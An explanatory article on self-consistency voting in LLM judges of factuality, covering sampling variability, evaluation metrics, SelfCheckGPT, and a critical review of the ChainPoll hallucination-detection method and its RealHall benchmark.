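# Self-consistency in LLM judges of factuality: voting over repeated justifications

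## What an automated factuality judge does and why its verdicts vary

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that sometimes contains hallucinations, which are claims that are false or unsupported by the source material. A person can find them by checking the text line by line, but that takes time and money, so developers often use another language model, called an LLM judge. It reads the text, looks for factual errors and returns a verdict.

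The judge may give a different verdict if asked again, though. One remedy is self-consistency, in which the same judge reasons its way to a verdict several times and the most common verdict is kept. How much this can help depends on where the variation comes from and on whether the judge makes the same mistakes in every run.

### The judge's task

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Eiffel Tower opened and how tall it is. The chatbot replies, "The Eiffel Tower opened in March 1889 and is 330 metres tall." A developer puts the question and the reply into a prompt for the judge and asks whether the reply contains a hallucination. In some applications, the prompt also includes a reference text, such as the documents the chatbot was supposed to use for its answer.

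The judge returns a justification and a verdict. The justification is its reasoning, for example that officials inaugurated the Eiffel Tower on 31 March 1889, that 330 metres is the right height if one counts the antennas, and that both claims are therefore correct. The verdict is the final label, here "no", meaning no hallucination.

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. A language model produces text from left to right, so the reasoning can affect the verdict only if it comes first. In *ChainPoll*, a paper on hallucination detection from the company Galileo, Friel and Sanyal (2023) criticise an earlier method because some of its prompts asked for the answer before the explanation.

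Some judges give a verdict without explaining it. In one experiment in *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked for a single digit, 0 for a summary consistent with its source and 1 for an inconsistent one. What counts as an error also depends on the prompt. Theirs lists added information, contradictions, wrong names, wrong dates and omissions, so a judge could fail a summary in which every statement is true and supported, only because a key point is missing.

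### Two kinds of hallucination

Friel and Sanyal distinguish open-domain hallucinations, which are false claims about the world, from closed-domain hallucinations, which are departures from a specific reference text. One occurs without the other more often than one might expect.

The judge might check the reply against a leaflet that reads, "Gustave Eiffel's company finished the tower at the end of March 1889. It opened to the public on 15 May." The reply then has two faults, because the leaflet contradicts the March opening and does not mention the height. "330 metres" is therefore a closed-domain hallucination even though it is true. Conversely, a reply can be faithful to its source and still be false, as it would be if the leaflet misprinted the height as 230 metres and the chatbot copied the figure.

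In the closed-domain case, all the evidence is in the prompt, and the judge's task is to read it carefully. This can be easy, as in Haldar and Hockenmaier's example of an article about a white humpback whale off the coast of New South Wales, paired with a summary in which someone has captured the whale off the Western Isles. It can also take some arithmetic. Friel and Sanyal use DROP, a set of reading questions whose answers may require subtracting one number in a passage from another. In the open-domain case, a judge without a search tool can rely only on what it learned in training, so if it learned the wrong opening date, the prompt contains no evidence to correct the mistake.

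Claims that are true but unsupported by the source are hard to label, even for people. In FaithBench, a collection of summaries by ten language models, human annotators gave such claims a separate label, "benign". Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran a judge over these summaries with human-annotated examples in its prompt. The judge labeled 50 of the 84 benign summaries consistent and 34 inconsistent. Neither verdict is clearly wrong, because the answer depends on whether the user wants truth or strict adherence to the source, so the researchers excluded benign cases when they measured accuracy.

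### Why the same prompt gives different verdicts

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It then adds that token to the text and starts over. A setting called temperature, T, controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

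p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one gives the others more of a chance. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this out for four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Imagine that these are the candidates for the first word of the Eiffel Tower justification:

| First word | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
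|---|---|---|---|
| "Officials" | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| "Visitors" | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| "Eiffel" | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| "Paris" | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, the judge starts with something other than "Officials" in more than a third of runs. A justification that begins "Officials inaugurated the tower on 31 March 1889" is likely to end in "no hallucination", while one that begins "Visitors first climbed the tower in May 1889" is likely to end in the opposite verdict. The model is the same in both runs, but each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a different first word can change the verdict.

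Two runs of the judge are nearly certain to differ somewhere over a whole justification. If the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, a 200-token justification would follow the most likely path only about 13% of the time. Most of these differences are harmless, because two runs can word their reasoning quite differently and still reach the same verdict. In effect, the judge has some probability of answering "yes" on a given item, and each run is one draw. That probability may be close to 1 for a plain error, but it could be anywhere between 0 and 1 for the loosely worded claim about March.

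A judge's output often varies between runs even when the temperature is set to zero, which should make it the same every time. The formula would divide by zero at this setting, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token at each step instead, which is known as greedy decoding and involves no random draw. For example, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI judges still changed some of their verdicts at temperature zero.

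The model's scores for tokens can change because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can alter the last digits of a sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that names this as the main cause, since the batch size varies with the server's load and the user controls neither. The change in the scores is tiny and matters only when two tokens are almost tied.

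Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often that happens. They ran a small model over 32,640 token choices, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed 62 times, or 0.19% of the time, always where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. Nothing changed when they reran the texts alone, which suggests that batching caused the changes. Even a rate of 0.19% can matter in a long answer, because it contains many token choices. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, with a coarser number format, 53.8% of the generated texts differed in at least one token between the two conditions before the researchers applied their remedy. A different token need not mean a different verdict, so this figure overstates the problem for a judge, but it does show that temperature zero doesn't guarantee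 identical output.

### Stability, accuracy and bias

A judge's stability is how often repeated runs return the same verdict, right or wrong. Its accuracy is how often its verdict matches a human label. Its bias is a tendency to err in one direction, such as passing claims it should reject. People can easily mistake one of these for another, especially stability for accuracy, because anyone can measure stability by running the judge twice, while measuring accuracy requires labels.

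Say that human annotators read "opened" as "opened to the public" and label the Eiffel Tower reply a hallucination. The right verdict is then "yes". Ten runs of a judge might come out in any of these ways:

| | Most runs right | Most runs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | "yes" in 10 of 10 runs | "no" in 10 of 10 runs |
| **Unstable** | "yes" in 6 of 10 runs | "no" in 6 of 10 runs |

The top right cell is the dangerous one because, to someone without the label, ten identical verdicts look just as reassuring there as in the cell beside it. A judge falls in this cell if, for example, it has learned 31 March as the opening date and starts every justification from it. Such a mistake is a consistent error, and a vote among the runs will return the same wrong verdict.

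Raising the temperature can make a judge less consistent without making it much less accurate. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), a single call to the judge was right 71–73% of the time at every temperature from 0 to 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge's repeated scores for the same item varied far more as the temperature rose, with a standard deviation of 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1. Its average scores still ranked the items about equally well, though averaging five scores removes much of the noise.

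A judge can have good figures for either of the other two and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested judges that choose the better of two responses. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself across repeated runs, the highest in the study. It also had the strongest position bias, which means it favoured a response because of where it appeared in the prompt. One position won about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. A judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly stable without evaluating either response. Factuality judges usually see one response at a time, so this kind of position bias does not directly apply to them, but they can also be consistent and biased.

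An LLM judge can be too lenient even when its overall error rate is low. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check whether short science answers contained specific claims. Only 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong, but almost all of those errors were lenient. It marked 10.4% of absent claims as present and only 0.1% of present claims as absent. Anyone using this judge to screen answers would let through too many bad ones, and the overall error rate would not reveal the problem.

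Repeated runs of the same prompt also don't test whether the verdict depends on the prompt's wording. When Yagubyan reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A judge can therefore be consistent across runs of each prompt and still reach a different verdict when the prompt is reworded.

### The measures

Plain accuracy misleads when hallucinations are rare. If 10 of 100 replies contain a hallucination, a judge that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time but catches none of them. Balanced accuracy instead averages the accuracy on hallucinated replies and the accuracy on clean ones, which gives this judge (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%. A judge that catches 7 of the 10 hallucinations and clears 81 of the 90 clean replies gets (70% + 90%) / 2 = 80%, although its plain accuracy is 88%, lower than the first judge's 90%. Balanced accuracy still doesn't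 show whether a judge errs toward leniency or strictness, and Zhu's lenient judge would score just under 95%.

Some methods give each item a score instead of a yes or no, such as the vote share, which is the fraction of runs that answered "yes". AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks items. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Suppose the Eiffel Tower reply gets a vote share of 0.4 and another hallucinated reply gets 0.8, while three clean replies get 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The hallucinated reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one hallucinated and one clean reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

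AUROC measures how well a judge ranks replies, whatever the threshold between "yes" and "no", so a judge can rank well and still classify poorly if the threshold is badly placed. If the five replies above need a majority of "yes" votes to count as hallucinated, the judge misses the Eiffel Tower reply and wrongly flags a clean one, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 of the votes raises balanced accuracy to 83% without changing the ranking.

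Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, either between a judge's own runs or between different judges, and corrects it for chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier, who use it for both purposes, give the formula as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each label occurs. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. By a common convention, 0.8 or more counts as good.

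If a judge rates 100 replies twice, answers "yes" 10% of the time and gives conflicting verdicts on 10 replies, the observed disagreement is 0.10. Two random verdicts with those frequencies would differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.44. If the judge had answered "yes" half the time, chance disagreement would be 0.50 and alpha would be 0.80, even though raw agreement would still be 90%. Alpha therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the judge, so comparing alphas from different datasets is risky.

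High alpha does not imply accuracy either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with three human annotators on legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. In rating how comprehensive the reasoning was, the judges agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.41, and the humans at only 0.09. Yet each judge's scores correlated weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. Because the annotators disagreed so much, their average is an unreliable standard, which may explain some of the weak correlation.

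## From voting on answers to voting on verdicts

Researchers first used self-consistency to answer questions and later to judge texts. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for tasks such as school mathematics, where it works well partly because wrong votes can split among many different numbers. A judge giving yes-or-no verdicts loses part of that benefit, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

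### The original method

In self-consistency, the prompt first shows the model a few worked examples so that it reasons before it answers. The model then answers the same question many times at a temperature above zero, so its reasoning varies between runs. Finally, a program extracts the answer at the end of each run, discards the reasoning and returns the most common answer.

In one of the test questions, Henry goes on a 60-mile bike trip. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and Google's PaLM model has to work out the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, it left out the second stop, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled run subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another put the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25. The two runs use different reasoning, but the program counts them as two votes for the same answer.

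If m runs give the answers a_1 to a_m, the final answer is

â = arg max_a Σ_{i=1}^{m} 1(a_i = a)

The term 1(a_i = a) equals 1 if run i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of votes for a, and "arg max" picks the answer with the most. The reasoning doesn't appear in the formula. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the run's text, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, PaLM was right 74.1% of the time with weights and 74.4% without.

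Self-consistency chooses an answer by what is called a majority vote, but the winner only needs more votes than any other answer, which can be far less than half. The program also has to detect when two answers are the same, so the method suits numbers, multiple-choice options and yes-or-no verdicts better than free text.

The gains were large for the models of 2022. These are the results for code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, with 40 runs per question:

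| Benchmark | One greedy answer | Vote over 40 runs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 17.9 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 39.8% | 52.0% | 12.2 |
| SVAMP (maths word problems) | 75.8% | 86.8% | 11.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 73.4% | 79.8% | 6.4 |
| ARC-challenge (multiple-choice science) | 83.6% | 87.5% | 3.9 |

Most of the gain usually came from the first 5 or 10 runs.

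Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so voting has fewer to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that 20 runs raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 0.4 points, or one question out of 250, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 15 runs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 98% to 99.6%. Loo had another model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so this isn't an exact test of the original method.

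A small gain in accuracy can still remove a large share of the remaining errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared a single run with a vote over eight runs on MATH-500. The vote added 1.1 points for models that reason before answering and 3.5 points for models that don't. But the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with, and the vote removed about a quarter of the errors in each group.

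### How a minority of runs can win

Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, tend to end at the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. Suppose ten runs on the question about Henry give these answers:

- 25 (correct): four runs
- 40, from ignoring the second stop: two runs
- 45, from stopping at the position of the second stop: two runs
- 35, from adding 20 and 15: one run
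- 5, from subtracting 15 from 20: one run

Only four of the ten runs are right, but 25 wins because no other answer has more than two votes. If all six wrong runs had answered 40, the correct answer would have lost six to four.

This happens often in practice. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The correct answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, but it appeared in more than half of the runs on only 20%. More than half of the problems that voting got right were therefore ones that the model usually got wrong.

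In the same data, at least one run found the correct answer on 88% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 runs. Additional runs only make the most common answer more certain to win, whether or not it is correct.

How much the mistakes scatter depends on the task and the model. Althoubi measures this by the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. In the example above, the six wrong runs form 15 pairs, and two of them match, so the probability is 2/15, or about 0.13. Althoubi applied the measure to Qwen3, an open-weight model whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing anything else. The table gives the results for the version with 8 billion parameters. The last row follows from the definition and was not measured.

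| Benchmark | Possible answers | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | Unlimited | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | Unlimited | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 4 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Any yes-or-no verdict | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two model sizes. This makes it harder for a correct minority to win the vote. But the model was also wrong less often with reasoning on, so fewer problems depended on a correct minority winning. Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

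Factual mistakes may vary less between runs than arithmetic mistakes, since a model that has learned a wrong date can repeat it every time. *SSRL* (2025) reports that voting brings only marginal gains on the kind of questions people ask a search engine. The paper suggests that the same wrong answers may recur across runs, although its experiment didn't test that explanation.

### Why wrong verdicts cannot scatter

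Suppose again that the right verdict on the Eiffel Tower reply is "yes", because "opened" means "opened to the public". Ten runs of a judge might go like this:

| Reasoning | Runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The tower opened to the public in May | 4 | "Yes" |
| The tower opened on 31 March | 3 | "No" |
| The height is right (the run never checks the date) | 2 | "No" |
| "Opened" can refer to the inauguration | 1 | "No" |

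Four of the ten runs follow the correct line of reasoning, which makes it the most common one. The other six runs make three different mistakes, which occur three times, twice and once. All three mistakes lead to "no", and the program counts verdicts, so "no" wins by six votes to four.

The share of correct runs that a vote needs follows from the number of possible answers. Suppose there are K of them, each run is right with probability q, and the wrong runs spread evenly over the other K − 1 answers. Each wrong answer then has a probability of (1 − q)/(K − 1). With enough runs, the correct answer wins if

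q > (1 − q)/(K − 1)

which simplifies to q > 1/K. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, derives this threshold for multiple-choice questions. With ten options, the correct answer can win with just over 10% of the runs, and with four options it needs just over 25%. With two, it needs more than half.

Voting works best when the wrong answers are spread evenly across the options. If every wrong run picks the same option, the correct answer needs more than half of the runs to win, however many options there are. This is always true of a yes-or-no verdict because it has only one wrong option.

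Voting can still be useful for a judge. A yes-or-no question is also easier to get right, because a guess succeeds half the time, whereas a guess at Henry's mileage would almost always fail. But with only two possible verdicts, the correct one can't win with a minority of the votes, so repeated voting on any item favours the verdict that a single run is already more likely to give.

Wang and colleagues' results show that voting can still help when there are only two possible answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it raised PaLM's accuracy from 74.2% to 78.4%. But it did not help a model that was only guessing. When UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, had to say whether a coin was still heads up after four flips, it was right 50.4% of the time with one answer and 50.5% with a vote.

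RTE, which asks whether one text supports a given statement, is the closest of their tests to a factuality judge's work. Voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 79.1%, for a single answer with reasoning, to 86.3%. PaLM scored 84.8% when it answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. Most of the gain from voting therefore recovered accuracy that reasoning had lost, and voting beat direct answering by 1.5 points.

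A correct verdict can also rest on incorrect reasoning. One StrategyQA question is whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. PaLM's greedy answer was "yes", while two sampled answers were correctly "no". One of them compared the populations of the Albanys in Georgia and New York, but Wang and colleagues note that its figures weren't quite right. Voting counts only the verdicts, so the winning side's justifications may still contain false claims.

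### Resampling the writer or the judge

The name self-consistency also covers a different way to detect hallucinations, which is to ask the model that wrote a text to write it again. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, generate 20 new responses to the original prompt at a temperature of 1. They then take each sentence of the original text and ask a language model whether each new response supports it. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score of sentence i is the average over the N responses:

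S(i) = (1/N) Σ_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n

Here, x_i^n is the result of checking sentence i against response n (the n is a label, not a power). If 14 of 20 new responses support the sentence about the Eiffel Tower and 6 don't, its score is 0.3. A higher score means a hallucination is more likely.

*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can work. A model that has learned the answer puts most of the probability on it, while a model that hasn't spreads the probability over several plausible answers. Wang and colleagues' method also relies on this scattering, which lets the right answer win the vote, while SelfCheckGPT uses it as a sign of a mistake.

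Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 biographical passages by GPT-3, after human annotators had labeled all 1,908 sentences for accuracy. The area under its precision–recall curve was 93.4 out of 100 for finding inaccurate sentences and 67.1 for finding accurate ones. Random scores would give 73.0 and 27.0, the share of sentences in each class. The correlation between its passage scores and the human labels was 0.78 with 20 new responses and 0.76 with 4. It rose to 0.86 when the researchers replaced the new responses with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, so agreement among responses is a useful substitute for a reference text, though not as good as a real one.

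Later work suggests that better checking adds little. In *SelfCheckAgent*, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) used GPT-4o for the support checks on the same passages. Asking it to reason first raised the score from 94.0 to 94.1 for inaccurate sentences and from 74.1 to 75.0 for accurate ones. Xue and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the best result any method could get from agreement among one model's responses, and the best existing methods already came close to that estimate.

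Voting by a judge leaves the text as it is and repeats the assessment instead. ChainPoll, for example, asks a judge for five reasoned verdicts on the same text. The two approaches have different requirements and costs:

| | Resampling the writer | Resampling the judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Same in every run** | The original question | The text and any reference |
| **Different in every run** | The response | The justification and verdict |
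| **Access needed** | The model that wrote the text, and its prompt | The text, and a model to judge it |
| **Calls for an eight-sentence passage** | 20 new passages and 160 support checks | 5 assessments |

The 160 support checks are short, but each requires reading a whole passage. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that this is computationally heavy. They also tried replacing the language model with a small classifier, which needed less computation and was nearly as accurate, with a score of 92.5 for inaccurate sentences. A judge needs fewer calls, but in each one it must write a full justification and reread the reference text, which takes a lot of computation if the reference is long.

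The approaches also catch different errors. Resampling the chatbot's response reveals claims that the chatbot is uncertain about. If it gives a date as March, May and June in three responses, the date is suspect, even if no judge can identify the right one. But if the chatbot has learned the wrong date, its responses will agree and the error will go undetected. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), such repeated errors do not become rarer as models get larger, although other errors do.

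Agreement among responses is also little evidence that a text follows its source. The chatbot may say "330 metres" every time because it knows the figure, but a judge with the leaflet can notice that the leaflet doesn't support it. A judge can also assess a text by a person or an unknown model, and it can catch a mistake that the writer always makes, as long as the judge doesn't make the same one. Resampling the writer can raise false alarms about true but minor details, because most of the new responses may omit them.

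When a writer's responses contradict one another, at least some of them are wrong. But a judge's verdicts can split even when the text is accurate, because the judge may be unsure how to read a word such as "opened".

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, compared resampling the writer with asking a judge, and resampling did better. On Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers to SVAMP maths problems, the best measure of agreement among responses had an AUROC of 0.88, while the best judge had 0.51, barely above chance. But the comparison favoured resampling, which used 15 extra responses. The judge ran only once and had to reply with just a label, without working through the problem.

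The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.24 to 0.29 lower than that of the best agreement measure on the two maths benchmarks, but only 0.09 to 0.11 lower on two sets of open-ended factual questions. The ban on reasoning may explain part of this difference, since arithmetic is hard to check without working through the steps. The models were also already old at the time, and Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer judges or other prompts might do better.

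## ChainPoll: five reasoned yes-or-no judgments

ChainPoll, which Friel and Sanyal published in October 2023, applies self-consistency to hallucination detection. A judge reasons about the same text several times, and the text's score is the share of runs that find a hallucination. ChainPoll clearly beat the other methods Friel and Sanyal tried on their own benchmark. But their results suggest that much of the lead comes from a carefully written prompt, and they do not report how well a single run performs.

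### From five verdicts to a score

The method has three steps:

1. Ask the judge, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, whether the text contains a hallucination. The prompt tells it to reason first and then answer yes or no.
2. Run the same prompt again, typically for five runs in all.
3. Divide the number of "yes" verdicts by the number of runs.

Friel and Sanyal put considerable effort into the prompt. They call its style "detailed CoT" (chain of thought), because it makes the judge write a specific and systematic explanation. The paper doesn't print the prompt, but it prints one of the resulting justifications. In that example, a chatbot had answered a question about Covid-19 by describing a study of patients in hospital with severe influenza. The judge restated this claim, went through the four documents the chatbot had received, found no such study in any of them and concluded that the documents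 did not support the reply.

ChainPoll uses a yes-or-no question because this worked better than a numerical rating in early experiments, even with a single run. The paper gives no figures for these experiments. Galileo, the company behind ChainPoll, argues in its documentation that rating scales confuse judges because the difference between a 7 and an 8 isn't defined.

Suppose four of the five runs on the reply about the Eiffel Tower reason that the public could not enter until May, and answer "yes". The fifth counts the March inauguration as the opening and answers "no", so the score is 0.8. A majority vote would return "yes" whether three, four or all five answers were "yes". ChainPoll keeps the share of "yes" answers, which also gives some idea of how certain the judge is.

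The score is only a rough measure, because five runs allow just six values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1). Chance also has a large effect. If the judge has an 80% probability of answering "yes" to an item, five runs will produce a score of 0.8 only 41% of the time, 1.0 33% of the time and 0.6 20% of the time. Galileo recommends using the scores to find texts worth reviewing or to compare whole batches of texts, and warns that a low score on one example does not necessarily mean low quality.

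Galileo's explanation of why repetition helps is less convincing. It says that invalid arguments can lead to any answer, so the right answer is the most common. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the wrong verdicts all agree.

Five runs cost less than five times as much as one because, according to Galileo, OpenAI charges for the prompt only once when a developer requests several responses together, plus the text of each response. The savings are greatest when the prompt contains long documents. Friel and Sanyal thought GPT-4 was very good at finding hallucinations but too expensive for routine use. At 2023 prices, several justifications from gpt-3.5-turbo cost much less than one from GPT-4.

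### Correctness and Adherence

ChainPoll comes in two versions, which differ only in the prompt. ChainPoll-Correctness asks about open-domain hallucinations and ChainPoll-Adherence about closed-domain ones.

The two versions can give opposite results for the same reply. If the chatbot's leaflet doesn't mention the tower's height, a reply of "330 metres" should get a Correctness score near 0, because it is true, and an Adherence score near 1, because the leaflet doesn't support it. A reply that copies a misprint from the leaflet should get a Correctness score near 1 and an Adherence score near 0.

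In the 2023 paper, a high score means that a hallucination is likely. The scale is reversed in Galileo's product, where the Context Adherence metric is the share of runs that found the reply supported. A reply that four out of five runs reject scores 0.8 on the paper's scale and 0.2 in the product.

### Showing the reasoning to users

Each run produces a justification, so a developer can show one to the user as an explanation of the score. None of the other methods that Friel and Sanyal tested offers this. They acknowledge that the justification may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, but they still consider it useful because it gives the user an argument to check.

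In an example from Galileo's documentation, someone asked a chatbot which risk factors for infection the second case-control study in a set of documents had found. The chatbot named a recent hospital stay, living in a nursing home and antibiotic use. All three appeared in the documents, but not as findings of that study. ChainPoll's justification was that the document on the second study gave no specific risk factors, which a user could confirm by opening it.

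RAGAS, a competing tool, gave the same reply a perfect score. It splits a reply into separate statements and checks each against the documents. Some statements mentioned the second study and others the risk factors, but none preserved the false link between the two. A judge that reads the whole reply at once can notice such a link.

But a justification explains only the run that produced it. If the Eiffel Tower reply scores 0.8 and the user sees one of the four "yes" justifications, they can't tell why the fifth run disagreed. Showing one justification from each side would make it clear that the runs disagree about the word "opened".

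### The RealHall benchmark

Friel and Sanyal tested ChainPoll on RealHall, a benchmark they assembled from four existing datasets. They wanted tasks that were realistic, varied and hard for the models of 2023, and they rejected most of the benchmarks then in use. One they rejected was SummEval, which contains summaries by older and much weaker models. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 20% of those summaries, but in only 3% of the summaries ChatGPT wrote for the same documents.

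They also rejected HaluEval, in which ChatGPT produced many of the hallucinations on request. In its question-answering part, hallucinated answers averaged 66 characters and clean ones 14, so a program could tell most of them apart by length alone.

The four datasets they kept are:

- **Open Assistant prompts:** opening messages from a collection of dialogues for training a chatbot, covering many subjects and tasks.
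- **TriviaQA:** general-knowledge questions by trivia enthusiasts, which the model had to answer without any documents.
- **COVID-QA with retrieval:** questions about Covid-19, each with four passages that a search had picked from a collection of 250,000.
- **DROP:** the reading questions mentioned earlier, which require combining several facts from a passage.

The first two test for open-domain hallucinations and the others for closed-domain ones. In most of the experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo generated the replies, so the judge was largely assessing its own model's output.

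The labels came from three sources. Human annotators labeled Open Assistant replies in the earliest experiments. GPT-4 alone labeled the replies for TriviaQA and COVID-QA. For DROP, a program compared the words of each reply with the expected answer and labeled the reply a hallucination only if there was no overlap, so a partly correct answer was not counted as a hallucination.

### Results and the effect of the prompt

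ChainPoll had an average AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.673 for the next-best method, SelfCheck-BertScore. That method is a version of SelfCheckGPT that measures how similar the original response is to 20 new ones, so it also needed four times as many extra responses as ChainPoll.

Friel and Sanyal then replaced their detailed prompt with a plain chain-of-thought prompt and combined the verdicts in the same way as before:

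| Dataset | ChainPoll, detailed prompt | ChainPoll, plain prompt | SelfCheck-BertScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 0.697 | 0.629 | 0.555 |
| TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.784 |
| COVID-QA | 0.785 | 0.707 | 0.686 |
| DROP | 0.794 | 0.537 | 0.665 |
| **Average** | **0.781** | **0.673** | **0.673** |

With the plain prompt, ChainPoll lost its average lead, even though the judge still reasoned before each verdict and ran several times. About 60% of the total loss came from DROP, where the plain version did little better than guessing. On three other datasets, it stayed ahead of SelfCheck-BertScore by 0.02 to 0.07.

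DROP is different because checking an answer can require a calculation. For example, a passage might give January 1887 and March 1889 as the start and end of work on the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be how many months the work took. Neither the right answer, 26, nor a wrong one such as 24 appears in the passage, so the judge can't check the reply by looking for matching text. It has to find both dates, count the months between them and compare the result with the reply.

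Friel and Sanyal attribute the gap on DROP to this kind of reasoning. The plain prompt asked for reasoning too, so the detailed prompt probably made the judge work through every step, while the plain one let it skip some. They don't compare justifications from the two prompts, so this is a guess. It fits the TriviaQA result, though, where the judge mainly needs to recall a fact and the plain prompt lowered the score by only 0.029.

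### Weaknesses in the evidence

The paper's main gap is that it doesn't measure the effect of voting. Both versions of ChainPoll in the table used repeated runs, so the difference between their scores shows only the effect of the prompt. Friel and Sanyal don't report the score of a single run with the detailed prompt. Without that score, we can't tell whether the prompt accounts for most of the 0.781 or repetition added a great deal.

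The labels are another concern. Friel and Sanyal trusted GPT-4 to label two datasets alone because it disagreed with the human annotators no more often than the annotators disagreed with one another. But GPT-4 comes from the same company as the judge, gpt-3.5-turbo, and the two may share some mistakes. When both make the same mistake, the judge's error is counted as correct. ChainPoll scored lowest on Open Assistant, the dataset with human labels, although that dataset's varied prompts may simply be harder to judge.

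The authors also had a commercial interest in the result, since their company sells the method. They chose the datasets and engineered their own prompt with care, but ran the competing methods with those methods' original prompts or lightly adapted ones. They left out the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a language model for its support checks.

ChainPoll had no clear lead on SummEval, a benchmark Friel and Sanyal had rejected. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.43, against 0.46 for GPTScore, which rates text by the probability a language model assigns it, though ChainPoll came first on a second correlation measure. Friel and Sanyal argue that GPTScore did well there only because the older models often wrote near-gibberish, to which any modern model assigns a low probability. That is plausible, since GPTScore did poorly on RealHall (0.524), but the difference also shows how much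 the ranking of methods depends on the choice of benchmark.

### Later comparisons

Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) at Galileo partly answered the question about single runs in *Luna*, which compared ChainPoll with a single prompt, using gpt-3.5-turbo for both. The test covered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot bases its answer on documents found by a search. ChainPoll had an AUROC of 0.74 and the single prompt 0.66, measured against labels from GPT-4-turbo.

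This still doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because the single prompt asked only for a verdict, while ChainPoll also asked for reasoning. AUROC also favours the method with more possible scores. One verdict scores every reply 0 or 1, so many pairs tie and count as half, while ChainPoll's six levels can separate some of them.

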